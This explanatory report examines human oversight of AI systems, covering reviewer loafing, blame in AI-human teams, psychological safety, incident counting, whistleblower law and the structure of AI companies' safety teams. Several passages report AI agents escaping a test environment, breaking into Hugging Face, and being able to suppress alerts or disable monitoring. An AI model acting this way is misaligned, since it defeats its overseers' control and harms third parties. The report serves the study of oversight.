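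An employer might accept a reviewer who raises 375 false alarms for every 10 real problems if the AI agent has access to a hospital's records. In most jobs, though, somebody has to examine the extra flags, and a team that receives so many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. The reviewer has also left the difficult judgement to whoever reads her flags.

Medicine has a well-known version of this. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 specialist doctors in Pennsylvania said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests they thought unnecessary. Doctors have an interest in blaming lawsuits for needless tests, so the true figure may be lower. Medicine also differs from AI oversight because a patient can sue a doctor, while few people harmed by an AI system would learn a reviewer's name.

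Blame can also make a reviewer flag less if she has to answer for launches that her flags delay. Poland's job-centre advisers faced this pressure when their managers discouraged overrides. A reviewer who fears blame for both misses and delays may avoid difficult cases, for instance by passing them to a colleague.

### Who takes the blame in a team with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people blamed the human rather than the AI when a joint decision went wrong. In four studies with about 1,800 participants in total, people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants because of discrimination. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not show which member was at fault.

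On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated a human team member's responsibility between 7 and 14 points higher when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This held both when they judged somebody else and when they imagined being the team member themselves. In one study, participants gave themselves 55.6 points after working with an AI and 45.3 after working with a person.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as acting within limits set by others, and the person as the one free to question or overrule it. The data didn't support two other explanations: that working with an AI threatens people's sense of worth, and that people believe an AI has no mind.

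The researchers did not preregister these studies, which used imagined events with a known bad ending. They also asked people about responsibility after a mistake, not effort beforehand. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them felt as responsible as those who worked alone, but found fewer defects. An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer who accepts responsibility for an AI's mistakes will catch more of them.

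The tendency could also lead to unfair blame. A person who had only seconds to approve an AI's recommendation may seem to have been freer to overrule it than she was. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to relax when the car drove well. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but punishing her did not address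 Uber's decision to leave one person alone with a monotonous task.

### Designing a second check

Individual feedback has the best experimental support among the remedies for loafing. Cymek's 2018 experiments tested it directly, though only in short sessions in one laboratory. To use it, an AI company would need to include cases with known answers and report each reviewer's results separately, because a team average doesn't show who did the checking.

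The case for blind first judgements is moderately strong. Second inspectors loafed in the chemical-plant task only when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, and blind readings had a slight advantage in mammography. But blind and open pairs found similar numbers of targets in Cymek's 2024 experiments. Blind checks also take longer, because the second reviewer can't go straight to what the first one found. As a compromise, reviewers can record their judgements alone, then see each other's reasons and revise. The employer should keep the first judgements to see how often one reviewer simply gives way to the other.

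Some indirect evidence supports making a named person responsible for each decision. Skitka's students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, and research on social loafing consistently finds that people try harder when others can identify their contribution. None of the experiments above tested the simplest version, in which one named person is responsible for a decision and a second person checks a specified part of the evidence. The approach could fail if the named person lacks the power to act on what she finds, because she would then be blamed for harm she couldn't prevent.

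A biologist and a security engineer who read the same test results are less likely to miss the same danger than two security engineers are, which is the main reason to pair people with different expertise. They may also loaf less, since each can contribute something the other can't. But having different jobs did not help Skitka's crews, whose co-pilots were busy with multiplication, and experts from separate fields may each assume that a worrying result belongs to the other's field. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) recommends that air crews monitor and challenge the automation as they already do one another. A reviewer assigned to challenge the AI directly would at least have a task that her colleague isn't already doing.

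A pair of reviewers also needs a rule for cases that only one of them flags. The table shows how several rules would handle the 1,000 outputs from the first section if each reviewer caught 80% of dangerous outputs, flagged 5% of safe ones and made mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Dangerous outputs caught, of 10 | Safe outputs flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 8.0 | 50 |
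| A flag from either reviewer is enough | 9.6 | 97 |
| Both reviewers must flag | 6.4 | 2 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 9.0 | 7 |
| Reviewers score the danger, and the average decides | 9.7 | 50 |

The third reviewer would have to read only the 97 or so outputs on which the first two disagree. Averaging does best because it uses how worried each reviewer is, which a simple flag discards. These figures follow from the assumptions, and no experiment has tested the rules on people who check AI systems. Real results would be worse, since reviewers tend to disagree about hard cases, which the third reviewer is also more likely to get wrong.

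The right rule for combining reviewers' judgments depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A flag from either reviewer should probably be enough to pause an agent that is about to delete a company's records, because a needless pause does little harm. Averaging suits large numbers of similar outputs, but it is a poor rule for a launch, where several colleagues' mild approval could outweigh one adviser's well-founded alarm. A company should write down its rule before anyone reads the case, because otherwise a manager who wants to launch can treat a split opinion as permission.

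## Leadership and the freedom to raise concerns

A rule for handling disagreements between reviewers only helps if they are willing to record what they think. An evaluator who expects her manager to be annoyed by another late objection may keep a doubtful test result to herself, and so may the colleague who checks her work. Leaders affect this willingness through what they ask about, how they react to bad news, and what they do when a safety finding would delay a launch. If a manager asks every Monday when the tests will finish but never what they found, her team will conclude that the schedule matters more to her than the results.

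### What psychological safety means

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can raise problems or admit errors without punishment. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined the concept for teams in 1999. Her questionnaire asks, for example, whether colleagues hold mistakes against people and whether it is easy to ask for help.

Psychological safety depends on how a team treats people who speak up, whereas trust is something one person has in another. An evaluator can trust her manager to be honest and still expect the team to mock her if her warning turns out to be wrong. Speaking up can also be uncomfortable on a psychologically safe team. Telling forty engineers that their model isn't ready is unpleasant anywhere, but on a safe team she won't lose her next promotion over it.

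Some managers fear that psychological safety means low standards. Edmondson treats safety and standards as separate, because a team can forgive an honest miss and still insist that every tester record what she tried. But two studies give the fear some support. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported in 2023 that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks, though less so where people felt collectively accountable. Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found in 2011 that student teams who judged actions mainly by their results were more likely to cheat if they were also psychologically safe. Members of a launch team who speak freely could likewise persuade one another to skip a test.

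People also stay quiet because they think speaking up is pointless. In a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found that psychological safety was more closely linked to whether people held concerns back, while believing they could make a difference was more closely linked to whether they spoke up. A launch adviser whose advice never changes anything may say little even if she has nothing to fear.

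Psychological safety probably lowers an overseer's threshold for raising a flag more than it improves her ability to recognise danger. A leader who encourages people to speak up should therefore expect more false alarms as well as fewer missed dangers, and her reaction to the false alarms will determine whether people keep reporting.

### Why better-led hospital units reported more drug errors

In the 1990s Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. Detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. She concluded that detected error rates depend on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors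 have serious consequences.

A second researcher then studied the units without knowing her results or hypothesis. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, nurses in the two units with the most reports told him that mistakes were natural and normal to document. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error there felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

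Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit made. The better-led units might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. But when Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,033 nurses and 78 nurse managers in 78 units, they found that units whose nurses routinely looked for and discussed possible errors reported fewer of them, especially where nurses trusted their manager. Both results can be true, because good leadership may prevent errors and also lead staff to report more of the rest. Whether reports rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

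The clearest evidence that a poor climate hides problems comes from the American construction industry. In 2008 Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the injuries that 38 contractors had recorded for the safety regulator with insurance records for the same sites. Contractors with a good safety climate, where workers believed management took safety seriously, had left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 81% for those with a poor climate. If two such contractors each had 100 such injuries, the one with the good climate would record 53 and the other would record 19.

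### What a falling number of incident reports means

An AI company that counts the incidents its staff report has the same problem. Suppose it receives 60 reports in spring and 40 in autumn. Its systems may have improved, or its staff may be reporting fewer of the incidents they see. To find out, the company could have independent reviewers read a random sample of agents' logs in full and then check how many of the incidents they find had already been reported by staff.

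| | Spring | Autumn, if systems improved | Autumn, if staff went quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that staff reported | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents found in the sample | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Of these, already reported by staff | 18 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 12 (40%) |
| Estimated total (reports ÷ share reported) | 100 | 67 | 100 |

This method, which ecologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assumes that staff and reviewers find incidents independently. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the estimate will be too low. Small samples can also mislead. A drop from 18 out of 30 to 12 out of 30 would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the company would need a larger sample or several quarters of data before it blamed its managers.

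If reports of near misses fall while serious incidents continue at the same rate, staff are probably reporting less of what they see, because serious incidents are harder to hide. It is also a bad sign if outsiders are often the first to notice problems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

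Automated monitors count incidents without anyone needing the courage to report them, but their counts can still fall if AI agents suppress alerts or disable monitoring. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general noted that OpenAI had itself reported finding agents inside the company that could do both.

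A rising count is just as ambiguous. The state's lawyers say OpenAI told them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But on 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that under this framework the company would lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. A company that discloses doubtful cases will look worse than one that doesn't, so readers can't compare their totals without knowing what each company counts and how many agents it runs.

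### How strongly leadership is linked to safety

Several meta-analyses have measured how strongly psychological safety and safety climate correlate with outcomes. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and zero means no link.

| Link | Correlation | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety and learning behaviour, such as discussing errors | about 0.6 | Frazier and colleagues, 2017 |
| Psychological safety and sharing information | about 0.5 | Frazier and colleagues, 2017 |
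| Psychological safety and task performance | about 0.4 | Frazier and colleagues, 2017 |
| A work group's shared view of its safety climate and accidents | about −0.4 | Christian and colleagues, 2009 |
| One worker's view of the safety climate and accidents | about −0.1 | Christian and colleagues, 2009 |
| An organisation's safety climate and later injuries | about −0.2 | Beus and colleagues, 2010 |
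| Injuries and an organisation's later safety climate | about −0.3 | Beus and colleagues, 2010 |

Beus and colleagues found that workers' belief in management's commitment to safety predicted injuries better than any other part of safety climate. In 2013 Sharon Clarke found that leaders who inspired their staff were linked mainly to voluntary effort, such as suggesting improvements, while leaders who monitored work and corrected mistakes mattered more for whether staff followed rules. A safety team needs both kinds of leadership, because testers have to follow the protocol and also report odd results it doesn't cover.

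Much of this evidence comes from employees who each filled in a single questionnaire. If the same person rates her boss and her team's behaviour, her general mood affects both answers and can create a correlation even if the boss has no effect. The outcomes may also influence the ratings. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured will probably rate management lower, which would explain why injuries predicted climate at least as well as climate predicted injuries.

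The correlations with psychological safety are therefore probably too high. The correlations with injuries could be too weak, because workers in a good climate report more of the injuries that happen. Even if accurate, a correlation of −0.2 means that climate accounts for only about 4% of the variation in injuries. None of these studies measured how many dangerous AI outputs or models a team missed.

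#### Trials that changed what leaders do

Better evidence comes from studies that changed leaders' behaviour and compared the results with a control group. In 2002 Dov Zohar reported a trial with industrial supervisors. Researchers repeatedly asked workers what their supervisor had talked to them about, and gave each supervisor weekly feedback on how often those conversations concerned safety. Senior managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority. Supervisors who received the feedback began to talk about safety more often, while those in the control group did not. Among their workers, minor injuries fell and earplug use rose. The earplug result matters because recorded injuries might also have fallen if workers had stopped reporting them.

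AI companies could easily copy this by asking evaluators each week what their manager had asked them about. But a supervisor can see whether a worker is wearing earplugs, while a manager who often talks about model safety may still be unable to judge whether an evaluator's work is any good.

In a trial published in 2022, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some leaders to seek criticism from their teams and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, only sharing criticism had raised psychological safety. Interviews suggested that leaders who asked for criticism often became defensive or did nothing about it. Psychological safety was again measured by questionnaire, so the trial doesn't show that these teams caught more problems.

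Training people to speak up has a weaker record. In 2020, Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 interventions in health care and found mixed results.

### When safety delays a launch

Zohar argues that workers judge how much management values safety by what it does when safety conflicts with speed. On this view, delaying one launch for safety reasons may influence a safety team more than a year of speeches about safety.

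OpenAI's record on delaying releases for safety testing is disputed. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled his safety team in 2024 and cut months of safety tests on GPT-4o to a week. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress that cites a *New York Times* report about the months before the Hugging Face attack. Two employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and were told that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

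The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the company judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a statement of values. But OpenAI made the decision after a public scandal, when approving the launch would also have been risky for the company.

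Decisions that outsiders never hear about would be more revealing. A company could record how often safety staff ask for a delay, how often they get one, and what happens to those who asked. A high approval rate wouldn't prove good leadership, since staff may ask only when they expect approval.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. After the news site *Vox* revealed this, Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former employees from the ban. *Vox* then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

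Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to give up most of his family's wealth, was among those who refused to sign. A threat can deter criticism without being carried out, so the lack of public criticism from people who left before May 2024 is weak evidence of how satisfied they were.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them weren't regulated. They asked AI companies to drop bans on criticism over risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and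 that it already had an anonymous hotline.

OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it did not dismiss him over the concerns he had raised.

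### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A larger dispute began in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. All three had argued for keeping models "monitorable", which in practice means that people can still read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that on 1 September a news site published details of how OpenAI's newest model worked, and the company began to look for the source. Its investigators suspected an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and asked the three OpenAI researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt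 denies passing confidential information to the site.

| | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, one of the groups investigating the attack | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
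| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

OpenAI describes the case differently. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders write that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter covers, and that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once. A spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company hadn't approved Signal, the messaging app, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that it had no problem with Wang's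 access to the inbox itself. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the specific violations. The researchers say they never received a written explanation and never gave confidential information to outsiders.

Without the investigation file, outsiders can't tell who is right. Some facts favour OpenAI. According to the researchers, 394 of its employees had signed a petition to slow down AI development, so if the company had wanted to punish criticism itself, it could have punished hundreds of other people. Korbak had also posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so. AI companies also have good reasons to protect the design of their models, and Anthropic, too, excludes model designs from what its staff may share with METR.

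These facts don't answer the researchers' narrower complaint about contact with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that policies were still being developed during the Hugging Face investigation, and that people can't know what is allowed if normal conduct one month is grounds for dismissal the next. They feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among the outside assessors to which OpenAI promised access in November.

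Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but the effect he describes is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him. Employees who can't see the evidence behind the dismissals can judge only from the fact that three outspoken safety researchers lost their jobs, two of whom had just investigated the company's worst incident.

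OpenAI could measure any such effect by comparing the number of concerns that staff raised before and after 1 October, and by letting an outside body run an anonymous survey. It could also reduce the damage without publishing private details. A board committee could review the evidence and report whether the dismissals were justified, and OpenAI could set written rules on what staff may share with outside safety groups and through which channels. The three researchers asked for such rules, and OpenAI said it generally agreed with their recommendations.

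### California's complaint about OpenAI's culture

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He claimed that the attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, the state's lawyers also allege that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and broke its internal policies.

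No court has tested these allegations. The state makes them "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it believes them but doesn't know them at first hand. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

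Agents built by Anthropic and Google have also caused security incidents, which gives his reply some support. If companies with different leaders have similar accidents, one company's culture can't be the whole explanation. But they may all be under the same competitive pressure, and a shared problem doesn't excuse any of them. A general claim about culture is easy to make after an accident, when any earlier compromise looks reckless. To show that culture caused this attack, the state would need evidence of particular decisions, such as a warning that a named executive received and set aside. The reported warnings from two employees could become that kind of evidence if documents or sworn testimony confirm them.

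### What a resignation can show

People who resign publicly give widely varying reasons, though their resignations are often treated as evidence of bad leadership. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. That is a claim about how managers allocated resources, which company records could confirm or refute.

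Other departures are weaker evidence about a team's leaders. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, shortly after it announced the merger of its AI groups into Google DeepMind. He said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that Google had acted very responsibly. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage was leaving OpenAI. Brundage wanted more independence and wrote that no leading AI company was ready for much more capable systems.

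Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he didn't want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He objected to the whole industry and may have had an excellent manager. In other cases the public learns little more than that somebody has left. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* calls Chloé Bakalar, who left in August 2026, the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave OpenAI. The significance of those departures depends on how many people worked there and how many would normally leave.

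Suppose a safety team has 50 members, each with a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. On average, five will leave each year, but chance alone will cause eight or more to leave in about one year in eight. With four such companies, at least one will lose that many in about 40% of years, and journalists will write about that one. Researchers at AI companies can also easily find other jobs, which raises turnover even on well-led teams.

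Departures are stronger evidence if the safety team loses people much faster than comparable teams in the same company, if several people who left independently describe the same event, and if they give up money to speak. Among those who stay, satisfied employees rarely publish letters saying so, and unhappy ones may stay for their equity, out of fear, or because they think they can do more good from inside. A lack of resignations therefore doesn't show that a team is well led.

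### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

Most concerns should not require a resignation or a lawsuit. Companies can offer a manager to talk to, an anonymous hotline and a route to the board that bypasses the executives responsible for a launch. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Under its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic let staff anonymously report breaches of that policy to a designated officer, and promised not to use bans on criticism in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

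To show that people use its channel for raising concerns and that the channel protects them, a company needs more than a published policy. It could report how many concerns it received, how quickly it answered them, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who gave their names when raising a concern still worked there a year later.

California has made part of this compulsory through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the employer is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk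 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform their directors every quarter.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees who have no access to the company's files. But a message to METR or a journalist isn't on the act's list of protected reports, so the act does little to protect the kind of contact at issue in the OpenAI dismissals. It also doesn't cover contractors, who include many of the people who rate outputs and test models. An employee who believes her team is missing one in five dangerous chatbot replies may be unable to show a catastrophic risk,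 although other state laws protect her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it extends to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. The directive also protects people who go public, but generally only if earlier reports brought no proper response, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would be risky or futile.

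## How AI companies organise their safety teams

Most evaluators report a worrying result to their manager, and few need a whistleblower law. The response depends on whom the manager answers to, who funds the team and who can postpone a launch. Arguments about these arrangements are usually about whether a safety team is independent, but people use "independent" to mean at least four different things.

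### Four meanings of "independent"

A company can give its safety staff any of the following:

- a separate team, whose members don't build the models they assess
- a separate reporting line, which leads to the chief executive or the board without passing through anyone responsible for shipping the product
- a protected budget of money, staff and computing power that other departments can't take when they run short
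- power to delay or stop a launch, so that the team's "no" stands unless somebody more senior openly overrules it

A team can have one of these without the others.

| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024 | Its own leaders and a promised share of computing power | A way to enforce the promise; a say over launches |
| The safety committee of OpenAI's board, since 2024 | Power to delay a release; distance from management | A large staff to run tests for it |
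| Google DeepMind's assurance evaluators, 2025 | Separation from the people who developed the model | The decision itself, which a council made |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, under its 2024 policy | A share in the decision to release | Distance from research, because a co-founder who led the company's science held the post |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered this and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Such a promise is unreliable if the people who allocate the computers also want them for products.

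In September 2024 OpenAI said its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and Delaware's attorney general secured similar powers for the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee had four members at the time, all outside directors, who presumably relied on test results from the company's staff. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release.

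An organisation chart shows which teams exist and who they report to. To judge a team's budget, an outsider would also need records of how much computing power it asked for and received.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

Safety staff at AI companies have four main jobs: researching how to make models behave as intended (alignment), testing models before release, monitoring for misuse, and reviewing launches. The companies differ in how they divide this work, and much of what they have published about it is more than a year old.

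| Company | Who tests or advises | Who decides on a launch | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Specialists under the head of safety; the Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment, safeguards, security and red-team staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | October 2024 policy, since rewritten |
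| Google DeepMind | Evaluators outside the model's development team | The Responsibility and Safety Council | 2025 |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | A leadership group | February 2025 |
| xAI | A planned "risk owner" for each major danger | Not specified | 2025 |

Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of safety leaders, so its members probably include people whose managers now work in research. The rules in OpenAI's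 Preparedness Framework may have changed since, because the company announced that month that it was rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic spreads safety work across more departments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the work into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and many of its goals require different departments to coordinate. In 2025 the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, belonged to the policy department. This separated the team from the researchers who train the models, but not from the company's public dealings with governments.

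Anthropic's senior staff don't always agree on how dangerous its models are. The company asked its model Claude to review one of its risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude said the decision to raise the stated risk level had been "genuinely contested", with senior people arguing both ways. The disagreement is a good sign, since somebody evidently felt free to object, but it doesn't show whose view would have prevailed if the higher rating had delayed a product.

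Google DeepMind has the clearest published separation between building and testing. According to its technical documents for Gemini 2.5, people outside the development team ran "assurance" evaluations using test questions that the developers didn't see. The developers received only general lessons from the results, so they couldn't train the model to pass the tests. Other staff do alignment research and test for severe risks such as cyberattacks.

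Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews, which would leave more of the judgement to product teams. Less is known about xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A former employee told *The Verge* in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" there, but that is one anonymous person's opinion.

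### How many people work on safety

No published headcount is reliable enough to compare companies. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people, though Olson called the underlying estimate rough.

Other figures cover one group at one moment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, though his count depended on whom he included. The same month, members of Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024, but these percentages don't show its size.

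The main difficulty in counting safety staff is deciding whom to include. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees has 40 alignment researchers, 60 evaluators, 300 people who monitor misuse, 150 security engineers and 50 policy staff. It could truthfully report that 1% of its employees work on safety, counting only the alignment researchers, or 15%, counting all five groups. Including contractors, or researchers who spend two days a week on safety, would change the figure again. A useful count would list the jobs separately and convert part-time work into full-time equivalents.

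The number of people on a safety team, even when counted accurately, is a poor measure of the team's power. For example, hiring 50 more researchers won't help someone advising on a launch if they still get the test results the evening before the release.

### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023–2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more publicly than any of its competitors.

| Unit | Its job | What happened |
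|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for human-level AI | OpenAI broke it up in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Helping staff and the public understand the company's mission | OpenAI closed it in February 2026, after 16 months |
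| Safety systems | Safeguards and tests for OpenAI's models | Its head left in July 2026, and safety teams moved under Glaese |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | The company disputes a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 |

Some of the closures matter more for oversight than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Mission Alignment did little of Superalignment's technical research. Neither Mission Alignment nor AGI Readiness ran the routine tests on new models. The July 2026 changes came closer to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release.

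OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams when their leaders left. A separate safety team can depend heavily on one or two people with enough standing to defend it. If a company wants the team's work to continue after those people leave, it has to write the team's duties and budget into policy.

#### The move into research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving. OpenAI created the post of vice president of research and safety for Glaese and put the safety teams under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The Next Web reports that critics replied that a safety team inside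 research has less leverage to delay a product.

The move removed a separate reporting line, at least below the chief executive. It didn't formally change who decides on a launch, because the Safety Advisory Group had only made recommendations. Its practical effect depends on Glaese. She can raise a safety objection earlier and with more authority than someone outside research could. But she also has research goals to meet, and nobody below the chief executive is now in a position to challenge her on safety.

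#### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior people in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the denial and notes that both sides agree that different people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks.

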